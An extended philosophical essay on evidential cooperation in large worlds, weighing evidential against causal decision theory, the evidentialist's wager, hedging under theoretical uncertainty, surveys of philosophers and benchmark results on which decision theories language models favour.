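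A more careful evidentialist will not use the overall rates, because she knows things about herself that the study did not record. If the gene works by producing an urge to chew, she can notice whether she has the urge. Let g be her probability of having the gene once she has checked. Her decision is then no further evidence about the gene, so g is the same whether she chews or not. Chewing lowers her risk by 10g + 3(1 − g) percentage points, which is at least three, so she should chew. Philosophers call this the tickle defence and say that the urge "screens off" the gene from the choice. Oesterheld compares this to wet grass, which is no longer evidence of rain once you know that a sprinkler has watered the lawn.

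The defence depends on how the gene works. If the gene made people more likely to be persuaded by a particular argument for chewing, then being persuaded would be evidence of having it, and no earlier urge would have provided that evidence. So Oesterheld says only that EDT may recommend chewing, depending on what one believes about the causal link. His other reply, which doesn't depend on urges, is that the gene affects both the choice and the abscess, whereas similar deliberators are correlated because they reason similarly. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's revised CDT treat these two kinds of correlation differently, so their followers chew gum and also cooperate with copies.

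But the tickle defence could also undermine the evidentialist case for cooperation. If an urge can screen off a choice from a gene, perhaps a deliberator's knowledge of her own inclinations can screen off her choice from those of distant agents. Scott Buresh reasoned somewhat like this when Hofstadter tried a version of the donation game on him and other friends. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time and assumed that he was typical, so he expected six or seven of the twenty players to cooperate. He calculated that he would then make about three times as much by defecting, so he defected. He had used his inclination as evidence about the others and no longer treated the choice itself as evidence.

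Some evidentialists accept this result in Newcomb's problem. According to Vassend's *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (2022), the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey held that agents should take into account that they have already decided on an option. Once you know your decision, carrying it out gives you no further evidence about the prediction, so you may as well take both boxes. Vassend describes such refinements as ways for evidentialists to imitate CDT. A deliberator who adopted Jeffrey's version would find both r's close to zero, so she could call herself an evidentialist and still reject ECL.

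Oesterheld's argument requires the correlation to last until the choice is made. The best reason to think it does is that Buresh's inclination only roughly predicted where his reasoning would end. Similarly, you may have a hunch about the answer before you finish dividing 507 by 13, but the answer you reach is better evidence of what a calculator will display. How long the choice keeps this advantage over the inclination depends on how well deliberators can predict themselves, and idealized deliberators may predict themselves very well.

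Vassend's own objection to EDT doesn't involve predictors or genes. Sometimes the best option is an act, such as doing nothing, that will have no influence on the outcome you want. He argues that evidentialists cannot model such cases, because under EDT an act is never the best one if the agent believes it has no influence on the desired outcome. Holding common causes fixed, as the tickle defence does, doesn't help.

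An obvious reply is that EDT only covers how agents use their conditional probabilities, and that they may reach those probabilities in any way they like, including by causal reasoning. Vassend answers that EDT and CDT would no longer differ if there were no limits on how each side justifies its probabilities. He adds that real agents often lack precise probabilities and have to rely directly on the causal inference. He also argues that a full theory of rational action should both identify the best act and explain why it is best.

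The point about imprecise probabilities applies less to idealized deliberators, who may have better probabilities. The point about justification matters more for ECL. Evidentialists who rely on causal models to avoid bad advice about gum have to explain why they ignore those models when considering distant agents. The difference between common causes and shared reasoning might explain this, but they would then be defending something close to FDT.

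### What a causalist would commit to

A deliberator who starts with CDT might not stay with it. In another of Oesterheld's thought experiments, a perfect predictor called Omega tells you that it will copy you atom by atom tonight. Tomorrow you and the copies will play the donation game for a thousand times the usual stakes. Omega also leaves you a book on how to use self-hypnosis to commit yourself to any action.

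If a causalist does nothing, she expects all twenty players to defect tomorrow, leaving her with $5,000. If she hypnotizes herself into cooperating today, before Omega makes the copies, they will wake up with the same commitment and she will get $38,000. Hypnotizing herself would causally affect what the copies do, so CDT recommends it.

She can cover all such cases with one general commitment, which Oesterheld describes as acting from now on as she would now have committed herself to act. She would then cooperate with later copies of herself, and would take only the opaque box if the predictor studied her after she made the commitment. For the same reasons, Oesterheld expects a causalist who builds an AI to design it to reason this way.

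The commitment doesn't extend to distant civilizations. Their inhabitants are not copies of any later version of her, and nothing she does to herself now will affect how they decide. When she considers whether to commit to helping them, both r's are still zero, so she sees a sacrifice and no benefit. She also can't affect what a predictor concluded from studying her last week, so she will still take both boxes in that case.

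Oesterheld sees a partial exception in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the universe constantly splits into branches. The splitting would keep creating near-copies of a causalist, and they would inherit whatever she commits to now. Causal reasoning also favors having the person she will be tomorrow cooperate with the person she will be in thirty years. A causalist who committed to such cooperation would end up cooperating with a great many agents she could never meet.

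This is much less than ECL, as Oesterheld acknowledges. It covers only agents who descend from her, and most of them will share her values. He says elsewhere that agents with the same values have little need to cooperate, although they may need to coordinate. In the cooperation condition they mostly add to n_same, while the gains come from n_other. She could gain from an agreement with branches where her successors have come to want different things, but it would exclude civilizations that were never related to her. The Everett interpretation also has to be correct.

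Self-modification brings causalists closer to their rivals but doesn't produce agreement. The general commitment a causalist makes depends on when she makes it, so two causalists who reflected at different times would bind themselves to cooperate with different sets of agents, and neither would have become an evidentialist.

Oesterheld takes the commitment as a sign that CDT is flawed, since its followers want to stop following it. A causalist can reply that becoming irrational is sometimes useful, just as it would be useful to become unable to give in to blackmail, and that an act can be a mistake even when the disposition behind it was worth acquiring. More reflection on the case would not obviously change either side's mind, because they agree about the commitment's effects, including its drawbacks.

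### Why neither side can refute the other

Evidentialists often defend their theory by pointing out that they leave Newcomb's problem with $1 million, while causalists leave with $1,000. Philosophers call this the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. The dialogue *Newcomb University* uses it to make fun of causalists through a character called Causey, who keeps sticking fingers into a special kind of electrical outlet and regrets it only when the outlet turns out to be an ordinary one.

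Causalists reply that one-boxers had better opportunities. Someone who took both boxes and found the opaque one empty got as much as she could, since taking only the opaque box would have left her with nothing. Someone who took only the opaque box and found the million passed up another $1,000.

Each side judges the choices by its own theory. An evidentialist compares the winnings of people who choose one box with those of people who choose two, which amounts to asking which choice is better news. A causalist holds the contents of the boxes fixed and compares what the same person would have got from each choice. One-boxers do better on the first comparison, and two-boxers do better on the second. A deliberator who checks her theory by asking how well its followers fare will usually find that it passes, provided she measures this by the theory's own standard. The main exceptions are cases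 like Omega's copies, where she can see in advance that she will want to have become a different kind of agent.

A neutral standard for comparing decision theories would help. *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a collection of essays on the subject, describes Greene's "success-first" approach, which judges decision theories by how well they bring about what is ultimately valuable under certain idealized conditions. Applied to dispositions, it favours taking one box, even when both boxes are transparent and you can see the million. Evidentialists usually wouldn't take one box in that version, because once they see the money their choice is no longer evidence about it. Causalists will ask why we should judge dispositions when the question was which act is rational. The approach therefore settles the matter only for people who already accept judging dispositions by their success.

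Experiments can't settle the dispute over decision theories either. Oesterheld quotes Yudkowsky's observation that the dispute is about the consequences of decisions that nobody made. If you cooperate with an exact copy of yourself and do well, a causalist will say that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that you could have gotten more by defecting, and you can't go back and defect to check.

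Even a long record of success for superrational agents would not help settle which decision theory is correct. Oesterheld imagines a planet where agents regularly play cooperation games with near-copies of themselves, and where those with higher payoffs produce more copies. Superrational agents would gradually take over. A causal decision theorist can accept this prediction and still hold that each of them would have done slightly better by defecting in any given game.

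According to *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, the philosopher Adam Elga has argued that each theory is intuitively compelling in some cases. To settle the debate, one side would have to explain why the intuitions that favour the other are mistaken. Gallow's illusion of control is one such explanation. An evidentialist might offer another, starting from Oesterheld's suggestion that people who defect in the donation game often think they already know what the others will do. In everyday life people usually do know this, so their own choice gives them little evidence about what others will do, and they may have got used to ignoring such evidence even in the rare cases where it matters.

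Someone could accept either explanation after careful reflection. Her choice may depend on whether she trusts her judgment about boxes more than her judgment about duplicates, and more time or more facts would not obviously change that. This is the best reason to doubt that ideal reflection would end the dispute, but it is not conclusive, because someone may yet find a principle that both sides accept and that favours one of them.

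### What philosophers think

Surveys show how far ordinary reflection has got. In 2009, the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers asked their colleagues about Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld reports that about 30% favoured taking both boxes and 20% favoured taking one, and that specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) describes the 2020 follow-up, which surveyed around 2,000 philosophers on 100 questions. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the totals for all respondents, and *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a commentary on the survey, breaks them down by field.

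| Respondents in 2020 | Number | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Specialists in decision theory | 48 | 21% | 73% |
| Philosophers in departments comparable to those of 2009 | 470 | 28% | 43% |
| Specialists in those departments | 22 | 23% | 73% |

The figures leave out 714 people who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Of the other 1,071, 31% gave some other answer, such as being undecided. Among specialists in the comparable departments, two-boxing became more popular between the two surveys, but only 31 specialists took part in the first and 22 in the second, so a few people could account for the change.

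If expertise is a rough substitute for ideal reflection, these results suggest that deliberators would move towards CDT, and so away from ECL. But people who already like CDT may be more likely to become decision theorists, and students may learn the view from teachers who hold it. Undergraduates who took a side in 2009 split almost evenly. The survey doesn't show whether specialists who favour CDT came to it as they learned more or favoured it from the start.

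The commentary comes from someone who thinks the specialists are badly wrong and wanted to understand why academic decision theorists disagree so much with those on LessWrong, an online forum where several rivals to CDT took shape. Both groups have thought about Newcomb's problem at length and know the main arguments, yet they have settled on opposite answers. This disagreement is stronger evidence about convergence than the 73%, because it suggests that where people do their thinking can matter more than how much they do.

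Newcomb's problem is also an imperfect guide to views on ECL. Someone who takes both boxes will normally reject ECL, but someone who takes one could reject it too, because her choice is much more strongly correlated with a nearly perfect predictor's prediction than with the choice of a stranger in another civilization. The share of philosophers who one-box therefore probably overstates the support that ECL would have.

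People outside philosophy often cooperate for reasons unrelated to either decision theory. When Hofstadter tried his game on twenty friends, fourteen defected and six cooperated. Some of the cooperators had other motives, and one said he didn't want to be recorded as a defector in an international journal. Oesterheld also cites experiments in which people defected in a prisoner's dilemma 97% of the time when told that the other player had defected, 84% when told that the other had cooperated, and 63% when told nothing. Evidential reasoning could produce this pattern, because your choice is better evidence of the other player's choice when you don't already know it, but the usual explanation is that people reason badly. Oesterheld doubts that people have strong evidential intuitions in daily life.

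### What language models choose

Language models are now a second source of opinions about decision theory. Oesterheld and several co-authors published an early dataset of questions for testing them in 2024. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, have since built a benchmark called DTBench, and Oesterheld wrote most of its questions. According to Epoch AI, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends in a given case. Another 130 have no objectively correct answer and probe a model's attitudes, for instance by asking what to do in Newcomb's problem.

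Models that do better on the questions with correct answers also tend to favour EDT over CDT on the questions without them. The correlation is about 0.8 across all models and about 0.97 across Anthropic's. Most of the questions don't distinguish EDT from functional decision theory (FDT) or updateless theories, so "favouring EDT" here means little more than rejecting CDT. Some recent models choose FDT when asked to name the correct theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so 100 times out of 100.

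As models get better at decision-theoretic reasoning, they move away from causal decision theory, the one theory that rules ECL out. At first sight, this is the kind of convergence that supporters of ECL would hope for. Among philosophers, by contrast, the specialists are the most causalist group.

*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* found that every model tested took one box, but a commenter pointed out that some of them called the predictor "Omega", as people on LessWrong do and most philosophers don't. The models may have learned the answer from the same place as the name. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, another informal test, found that models took one box but smoked in the case where smoking is only a sign of disease. That combination fits both FDT and an evidentialist who accepts the tickle defence, but the post likewise suggests that the models may have picked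 it up from people who write about decision theory online.

The answers also change with the wording of the question. Claude Fable took both boxes when asked about Newcomb's problem in the ordinary way, and one box when told to ignore what most philosophers think. So it may have been deferring to experts in the first case, and its unanimous support for FDT didn't determine its choice.

Training can also shift a model's opinions. The Kimi experiment trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas between twins using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards it receives. Afterwards, the model was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory, though nobody had given it a new argument. If rewards can change a reasoner's decision theory in this way, AIs with different training might reach different conclusions about ECL, and each might be able to defend its own.

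Models differ more in how they play games than in what they say about decision theories. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. Without that information, all but GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With it, six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. One GPT model defected at every level. A Claude model cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher levels, where the argument for cooperating is strongest.

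Most of the models therefore respond to similarity roughly as an evidentialist would. But a stated percentage is much clearer evidence of similarity than a deliberator practising ECL would ever have, and a model might cooperate simply because it takes the mention of similarity as a hint to cooperate.

Anthropic gives decision theory as an example of a subject where people have to rely on argument because they can't practically check the answers. Agreement in such a subject is strong evidence only if the reasoners reached their views independently. If a hundred people learned an answer from the same book, their agreement is hardly better evidence than the book. Neither philosophers nor AI models have reached their views independently, since philosophers share a literature and teachers, and models learn from overlapping collections of text and sometimes from one another's outputs.

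Idealized deliberators could start from values, histories and examples that no human or model has had. This would make agreement among them more impressive, but also harder to predict from what present reasoners think. Disagreement among present reasoners is somewhat more informative, because it shows that people can understand the arguments well and still reject one another's conclusions.

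## Whether uncertainty about decision theory favours cooperation anyway

Deliberators who never agree on a decision theory might still agree on what to do. Someone who thinks causal decision theory (CDT) is probably right, but isn't certain, has to decide how much her doubt should affect her choices. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder, Oesterheld, Shulman and Treutlein, 2021) argues that an altruist in this position should usually act as evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct.

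### The wager and its premises

Their main example is Newcomb's problem with medicine in the boxes. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a predictor expected you to take B alone, and nothing otherwise. Under CDT, taking both boxes is better by one life, whatever B holds. Under EDT, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking B alone saves an expected 9.9 lives (0.99 × 10) and taking both saves 1.1 (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11), so taking B alone is better by 8.8 lives.

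Suppose you give EDT 1% credence and CDT 99%, and weight each theory's stakes by your credence in it. CDT then contributes 0.99 lives in favour of taking both boxes, and EDT only 0.088 lives in favour of taking B alone, so you should take both. But in a large world many other people face similar choices, and under EDT your choice is evidence about theirs. EDT would outweigh CDT if its stakes rose from 8.8 lives to more than 99. If your taking B alone makes it one percentage point more likely that another person does the same, that person adds 0.088 lives to EDT's stakes, so about 1,025 such people are enough. CDT's stakes remain one life however many such people there are.

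Like evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the argument works only for someone who cares what happens to distant strangers. It also requires a world with many people who reason as you do. MacAskill and colleagues consider this likely, and cite an estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future human lives. You also need some credence in both EDT and CDT, which they defend by pointing out that well-informed decision theorists still disagree. The stakes under the two theories must be comparable, so that 99 lives under EDT can count for more than one life under CDT. Finally, the argument requires a willingness to hedge by giving a theory more influence over your choice when it implies higher stakes.

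### From evidential decision theory to cooperation

In the worked case from the first section, helping brings a net gain of about 1.5 billion under EDT and a loss of 1, the deliberator's own sacrifice, under CDT. With 1% credence in EDT and 99% in CDT, her expected gain is about 15 million and her expected loss is 0.99, so she should help. She should still help if her credence in EDT is as low as one in a billion.

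If r_other is 0.01 instead of 0.2, the gain from helping falls to 100 million while the loss stays at about 500 million. Helping then brings a net loss of about 400 million under EDT and still a loss of 1 under CDT. Both theories favour declining, so her credence in each doesn't affect the choice. The wager gives her a reason to do what EDT recommends, which may not be cooperating.

This possibility doesn't arise in the medical example. Everyone who follows your lead there saves lives, which you value, so each additional correlated person strengthens the case for taking B alone. In ECL, however, like-minded agents who follow your lead divert effort from your cause. A larger world therefore raises the stakes under EDT but doesn't determine whether they favour cooperation.

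*Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* makes a related argument about which problems people should work on. It accepts that everyone should practise ECL in theory, but argues that this doesn't automatically give anyone a reason to behave differently. To have such a reason, people would also need to have distant counterparts with different values, and to find out what those values are, how common each one is and how to promote them.

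*Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* (Treutlein 2018) outlines wagers for the view that ECL has practical implications. But the stakes are less lopsided under uncertainty about the correlations than under uncertainty between CDT and EDT. An evidentialist who doesn't know whether r_other is 0.2 or 0.01 could gain 1.5 billion by helping if it is 0.2, or lose 400 million if it is 0.01. She should help only if she thinks 0.2 is at least 21% likely, so a tiny chance that ECL works is not enough to justify helping.

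Uncertainty about which rival to CDT is correct can matter just as much. MacAskill and colleagues say that their argument also applies to functional decision theory (FDT). But on the invented figures in the previous section, a follower of FDT expected a net loss of about 100 million from helping. Suppose a deliberator has 1% credence in EDT, 50% in FDT and 49% in CDT. EDT contributes an expected gain of 15 million, FDT an expected loss of 50 million and CDT an expected loss of less than 1, so she should decline. She should help only if her credence in EDT is at least a fifteenth of her credence in FDT. The wager can therefore make the dispute with causalists almost irrelevant while people who reject CDT still disagree about whether to help.

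### Reasons to hedge

Philosophers usually say that you should do whatever the correct decision theory recommends. MacAskill and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole answer. Suppose box A is empty, and a predictor has put $1 million in box B if it foresaw that you would take B alone. Taking A as well makes no difference under CDT, but under EDT taking B alone is worth $980,000 more. It seems clear that someone with 90% credence in CDT should leave A behind, since she loses nothing by CDT's standards and gains a lot by EDT's.

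They also imagine that a book arrives from the year 10,000 that explains, in terms that will convince everyone, which decision theory is correct. You can buy it for $5 before deciding about the medicine. An evidentialist would do better to save the $5 and take B alone, and a causalist to save it and take both boxes. So buying the book is a mistake whichever theory is correct. Yet it seems reckless not to spend $5 when as many as ten lives are at stake.

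These two cases support only the claim that what you should do can depend on your uncertainty about decision theory. The argument for hedging comes from another pair of cases, in which the stakes differ. In the first, the opaque box may contain a million doses of the cure and the transparent box contains a stick of gum. In the second, the transparent box contains a million doses, and the opaque box may contain a million doses and a stick of gum. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box in both cases, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. But most people would presumably give up the gum in the first case and refuse to give up a certain million doses for the gum in the second. MacAskill and colleagues also report a study in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT.

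A deliberator can reject hedging and follow My Favourite Theory, which means acting on whichever theory she thinks most probable. She declines to help distant agents if she has 60% credence in CDT, and helps them in the worked case if she has 60% credence in EDT. She has to accept some odd advice about the gum, but she avoids letting a theory she thinks is probably false determine most of what she does.

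Uncertainty about whether to hedge also leads to a regress, because she needs a further rule for handling that uncertainty and may be uncertain about that rule too. She could wager again, on the grounds that hedging matters enormously if it is right and that ignoring it gains her very little if it is wrong. But this reasoning already gives more influence to the view with higher stakes, which someone who follows My Favourite Theory refuses to do. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge and leave open whether people ought to hedge.

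### Putting the two theories on one scale

Hedging between EDT and CDT requires measuring the stakes under each in a common unit. Since the two theories differ only in their probabilities, MacAskill and colleagues propose using the same values for outcomes under each, so that a cured patient counts equally under both.

One might object that this choice of scale unfairly favours EDT. "The Evidentialist's Wager" compares this to a problem about total and average utilitarianism. Suppose one sets the scale so that the two theories assign the same stakes in a world with one person. In a world of a billion people, giving everyone a little more happiness then counts a billion times as much under total utilitarianism as under average utilitarianism, so total utilitarianism will nearly always prevail.

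They reply that the common scale for decision theories sometimes favours CDT. In one example, you can secure $10,000 for charity by taking a second box, or leave it and hope that the first contains $20,000. Your evil twin faces the same choice with half the money, always chooses as you do, and gives his winnings to an organization that undoes the charity's work. The stakes are $10,000 under CDT but only $4,800 under EDT, because leaving the second box is evidence that your twin gains too, and his gain offsets half of yours.

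This example shows that the scale doesn't favour EDT by definition, but it works only because you have one evil twin and no other counterparts. They concede that such cases will be rare in a large world. A better defence of the scale is that causalists and evidentialists can agree completely about what makes a world good, unlike total and average utilitarians. A causalist could still insist on a different scale, but in the worked case, with 1% credence in EDT, she would have to count each unit of value about 15 million times as heavily under CDT to change the result. She could instead adjust the scale for every decision so that the stakes were always equal. But with two options this amounts to following the more probable theory, and it would give a stick of gum the same weight as a million lives.

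### Tiny credences and attitudes to risk

In a large enough world, the wager could lead a causalist to act on EDT even if she thinks EDT is almost certainly false. Treutlein suggests that any credence in EDT above zero might be enough. This resembles Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger gets your wallet by promising a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems worth more than the wallet.

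In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Nguyen and Aldred accept this objection when someone is nearly certain of CDT and takes ECL seriously only because of the wager. They are uncomfortable betting on philosophical views that seem absurd, but they don't think anyone should be that confident in CDT. They also note that the same argument could favour other decision theories with especially high stakes. So a deliberator who lets a tiny credence in EDT override CDT may have to let an even smaller credence in some other theory override EDT.

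A deliberator might instead refuse to hedge because she dislikes risk. She might prefer saving one person for certain to a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38, although the gamble saves slightly more people on average. Wilkinson (2022) argues in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* that this preference makes little difference if EDT is correct. Her choice is evidence that vast numbers of other agents choose the same way, so she is in effect choosing whether they all gamble or all save one person for certain. Across so many gambles, the successes and failures will average out, and gambling will almost certainly save more people in total.

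His argument doesn't remove risk aversion about decision theory itself. Gambles average out when their outcomes are independent, or when the outcomes become less correlated as the agents get further apart. But if EDT is false here, it is false everywhere, so the bets of everyone who helps because of the wager succeed or fail together.

Ordinary risk aversion still wouldn't stop her from helping in the worked case. One kind of risk-averse deliberator gives a probability less weight than its face value, for instance by squaring it. At 1% credence in EDT, the gain then gets a weight of 0.0001 and is still worth about 150,000, against a sacrifice of 1. She would refuse only if she ignored small probabilities altogether or put a low limit on how much any gain can matter. Wilkinson thinks such attitudes have bizarre consequences when they lead people to turn down a moderate chance of an infinite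 gain, but a causalist can reasonably reply that her credence in EDT is not moderate.

### Opposed agents and infinite worlds

Some distant agents might tend to do the opposite of what you do. If they exactly balanced those who tend to do the same, your choice would on average give no evidence about what anyone else does, and a deliberator uncertain between the theories would have no reason to favour EDT's advice in the medical example. MacAskill and colleagues reply that you should expect more agents like you than unlike you, unless you have reason to think you are special. They add that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. If opposed agents were more common, the stakes would still be higher under EDT, but EDT would recommend taking both boxes.

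The appeal to coincidence is weaker than it looks, because knowing that there must be an imbalance doesn't help a deliberator who has no idea which way it goes. But her own case gives her some reason to expect more agents like herself, and that reason needn't be strong. If both correlations in the worked case were a million times weaker, helping would still bring a net gain of about 1,500 under EDT, enough to outweigh CDT even with 1% credence in EDT. The next section discusses how negative the correlations could be.

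Nguyen and Aldred discuss a wager in the other direction. If a deliberator's choice is evidence about countless strange events that she doesn't understand, she may have no idea whether the choice is good or bad overall. She could then act as if only her causal effects mattered, because that is the only case in which she knows what to do. They object that this principle would require many other uncomfortable wagers.

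Infinite worlds create a different problem, because ten doses each for infinitely many people add up to the same infinite total as one dose each. MacAskill and colleagues show that the wager can still work if one compares two acts by their expected value within larger and larger regions around the agent. The stakes under EDT keep growing with the region while those under CDT stay fixed, so any credence in EDT above zero is eventually enough for the wager to work. If helping produced a net loss, the same growth would magnify it. This method also conflicts with the plausible principle that a world is better if it contains the same people and some are better off while none are worse off. Anyone who keeps that principle, along with some other plausible assumptions, must accept that many infinite worlds cannot be compared. A deliberator who accepts this may find that EDT gives her no verdict on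 which to base the wager.

### How much agreement the wager can produce

Different attitudes to uncertainty lead to these choices in the worked case:

| The deliberator | 1% credence in EDT, r_other = 0.2 | 60% credence in EDT, r_other = 0.2 | Either credence, r_other = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes expected value across theories | Helps | Helps | Declines |
| Squares the probability of a gain | Helps | Helps | Declines |
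| Treats no gain as worth more than 50 times her sacrifice | Declines | Helps | Declines |
| Ignores theories with less than 5% credence | Declines | Helps | Declines |
| Follows the more probable theory | Declines | Helps | Declines |

The wager therefore produces the most agreement among people who are seriously uncertain. About a fifth of the decision theorists in the 2020 survey favoured taking one box. A deliberator who took this as a rough guide and gave EDT 20% credence would help in the worked case with any of these attitudes except the last. So two deliberators who disagreed sharply about decision theory could make the same choice, provided both were willing to hedge and they agreed about the correlations.

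Idealized deliberators may not remain so uncertain about decision theory. With centuries to think, one might find what she considers a proof of CDT and reduce her credence in EDT to almost zero. She would then cooperate only if she were willing to act on extremely small probabilities. Another might become equally sure of EDT and not need the wager. More reflection could therefore make the wager less effective, unless the deliberators also came to agree about hedging or about decision theory itself.

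The wager also affects the correlations it depends on. Under Oesterheld's rule about reasons, if a deliberator helps only because she is hedging, her choice gives her little evidence about distant agents who always follow the theory they find most probable. If most agents with other values do this, her r_other will be low, and hedging may lead her not to help.

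## How strongly distant deliberators' choices are correlated

An evidentialist, or a causalist who accepts the wager, still has to estimate how much evidence her choice gives her about agents in other civilizations. Two deliberators could agree on everything else and still disagree about evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) because one puts r_other at 0.2 and the other at 0.01. Reflection would reliably lead them to agree only if such estimates can be right or wrong and careful reasoners can find out which.

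### What large numbers can make up for

Oesterheld argues that even weak correlations can matter because there are very many distant agents (see the first section). If one agent's cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion others cooperates by one percentage point, the expected number of cooperators among them rises by ten million.

Oesterheld distinguishes ECL from Pascal's mugging, which also multiplies a tiny probability by a huge number. He argues that the mugger's victim will almost certainly get nothing, whereas ECL repeats a small chance across a vast number of nearly independent cases. If each ball in a box of a million has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, you can be confident that the box contains quite a few blue balls.

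This reply depends on the cases being independent. A rise of one percentage point might mean that each of the billion agents shares a little of her reasoning. It might instead mean a 1% chance that they all reason exactly as she does and a 99% chance that none do. The expected number of extra cooperators is ten million either way, but in the second case she will probably get none. This matters to a deliberator who ignores small probabilities, but not to one who maximizes expected value.

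The more serious problem is that like-minded agents make the same sacrifice. The table shows how the gain and the loss change with the size of the world in the worked case, where b is 10, c is 1 and r_same is 0.5.

| Agents of each kind | Loss from helping | Gain if r_other is 0.06 | Gain if r_other is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 51 | 60 | 10 |
| 1 billion | about 500 million | 600 million | 100 million |
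| 1 trillion | about 500 billion | 600 billion | 100 billion |

With enough agents, the gains from helping outweigh the deliberator's own sacrifice, which is why helping becomes worthwhile in the third column. But the sacrifices of like-minded agents grow at the same rate as the gains, so adding more agents can't make up for them. With equal numbers on both sides, r_other therefore has to be more than a tenth of r_same, or above 0.05.

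A useful comparison is the two-player game that Jim Buhler, who wrote *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, worked through in the *Appendix* to an earlier post on the prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, whatever the other does. A player who is unsure whether the two decisions are linked should cooperate if she thinks the chance of a link is above one in three, which is the loss divided by the gain.

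If a cooperator gives up 1 unit of value to provide 10, the correlation threshold for two players would be 0.1. In the large world, the threshold for r_other is 0.1 × r_same, which is 0.05 in the worked case and would be 0.01 if r_same were 0.1. So a large world makes cooperation easier to justify when all correlations are weak, as Oesterheld says, but r_other still has to be large enough relative to r_same.

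When payoffs don't simply add up, the threshold in Buhler's calculation also depends on how likely the other player is to cooperate if the two players' decisions are not linked. If a lone defector gets 5 instead of 4, for example, the threshold lies between one third and one half. Deliberators who agreed about every correlation could still disagree about whether to cooperate if they had different views of what unlinked agents do.

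r_same need not be far higher than r_other, even though a deliberator's near-copies share her values and nearly always choose as she does. r_same is an average over everyone who shares her values, and near-copies may be a tiny fraction of them. Suppose a million of the billion like-minded agents are near-copies with a correlation of 1, and everyone else, whatever their values, has a correlation of 0.02. Then r_same is about 0.021, and helping brings a gain of 200 million for a loss of about 21 million. Helping would stop being worthwhile only if near-copies made up at least about 18% of all like-minded agents. As Finnveden points out, your choice is the best evidence about people in exactly your position, but weaker evidence about many more people can matter more in total.

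Agents with other values may vastly outnumber those who share the deliberator's own, but she would gain from this mainly if a single act could serve many value systems at once. If there are a hundred equally common value systems and each helper picks one other cause at random, she has 99 times as many potential helpers as with only two value systems, but each is 99 times less likely to pick her cause.

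### Whether shared values strengthen the correlation

The main question, then, is whether a stranger who shares the deliberator's values is much more likely to decide as she does than a stranger who doesn't. Oesterheld doubts that people correlate only with close copies of themselves. He thinks decision theories are compatible with a very wide range of minds, so an agent who uses evidential decision theory can have all kinds of values. The suffering reducer and the art lover from the first section could follow the same argument for ECL, each substituting her own goals where it refers to what she wants.

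Oesterheld admits that it is hard to state general principles for how decisions correlate. He compares the problem to one in Kant's ethics. Kant held that you should act only on maxims that you could will everyone to follow, but to apply this test you need to know which maxim lies behind your act. The art lover can act on the suffering reducer's maxim if it is "help other values when the sacrifice is small", but not if it is "give up a little suffering reduction to create some art". Both maxims describe the same choice, so to find r_other a deliberator has to ask which features of her reasoning determined the choice, and whether agents with other values share them.

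DiGiovanni expects agents' choices to be much more strongly correlated when the agents share values. He applies this objection to humans and early AIs, and thinks it probably holds for advanced superintelligences as well. He has also questioned whether you should think of yourself as an algorithm rather than as a particular physical being. Someone who thinks of herself as an algorithm may be quick to conclude that she is deciding for every agent who runs it, and so may overlook how much the algorithm depends on her values.

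Buhler considers DiGiovanni's case a better version of his own, which he wrote in 2023 and no longer fully endorses. Buhler argues that for two agents' decisions to be linked, the agents need compatible decision theories. They must also process information similarly enough, and have seen similar enough evidence, to reach the same beliefs about whether they are linked. He thinks agents will seldom meet all these conditions by coincidence, just as animals that look and behave exactly alike usually share an ancestor and are much less often the result of convergent evolution. Linked agents will usually have similar genes, experiences or designs. These also shape what agents value, so agents linked to you will tend to share your values.

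Buhler asks which of two agents is more likely to make the decision you make after lunch: you before lunch, or a stranger elsewhere in the multiverse who accepts ECL but has no common origin with you. The obvious answer, you before lunch, supports his claim that a common origin strengthens correlations, but the example compares a near-copy with a stranger. In a large world, most agents who share your values may be strangers too. If you care mainly about suffering, for example, some others who do will have come to that view through entirely different histories, and Buhler's argument gives no reason to expect their decisions to correlate with yours more than other strangers' do.

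A common origin can also correlate the choices of people whose values differ. Two siblings may read the same paper about ECL and reason about it in the same way, though one wants to prevent suffering and the other wants a future full of art. If many distant civilizations contain people like both of them, each sibling's choice could correlate quite strongly with the choices of agents who hold the other's values. So Buhler's argument makes it likely that r_same is greater than r_other, but it doesn't show that r_same is anywhere near ten times as large.

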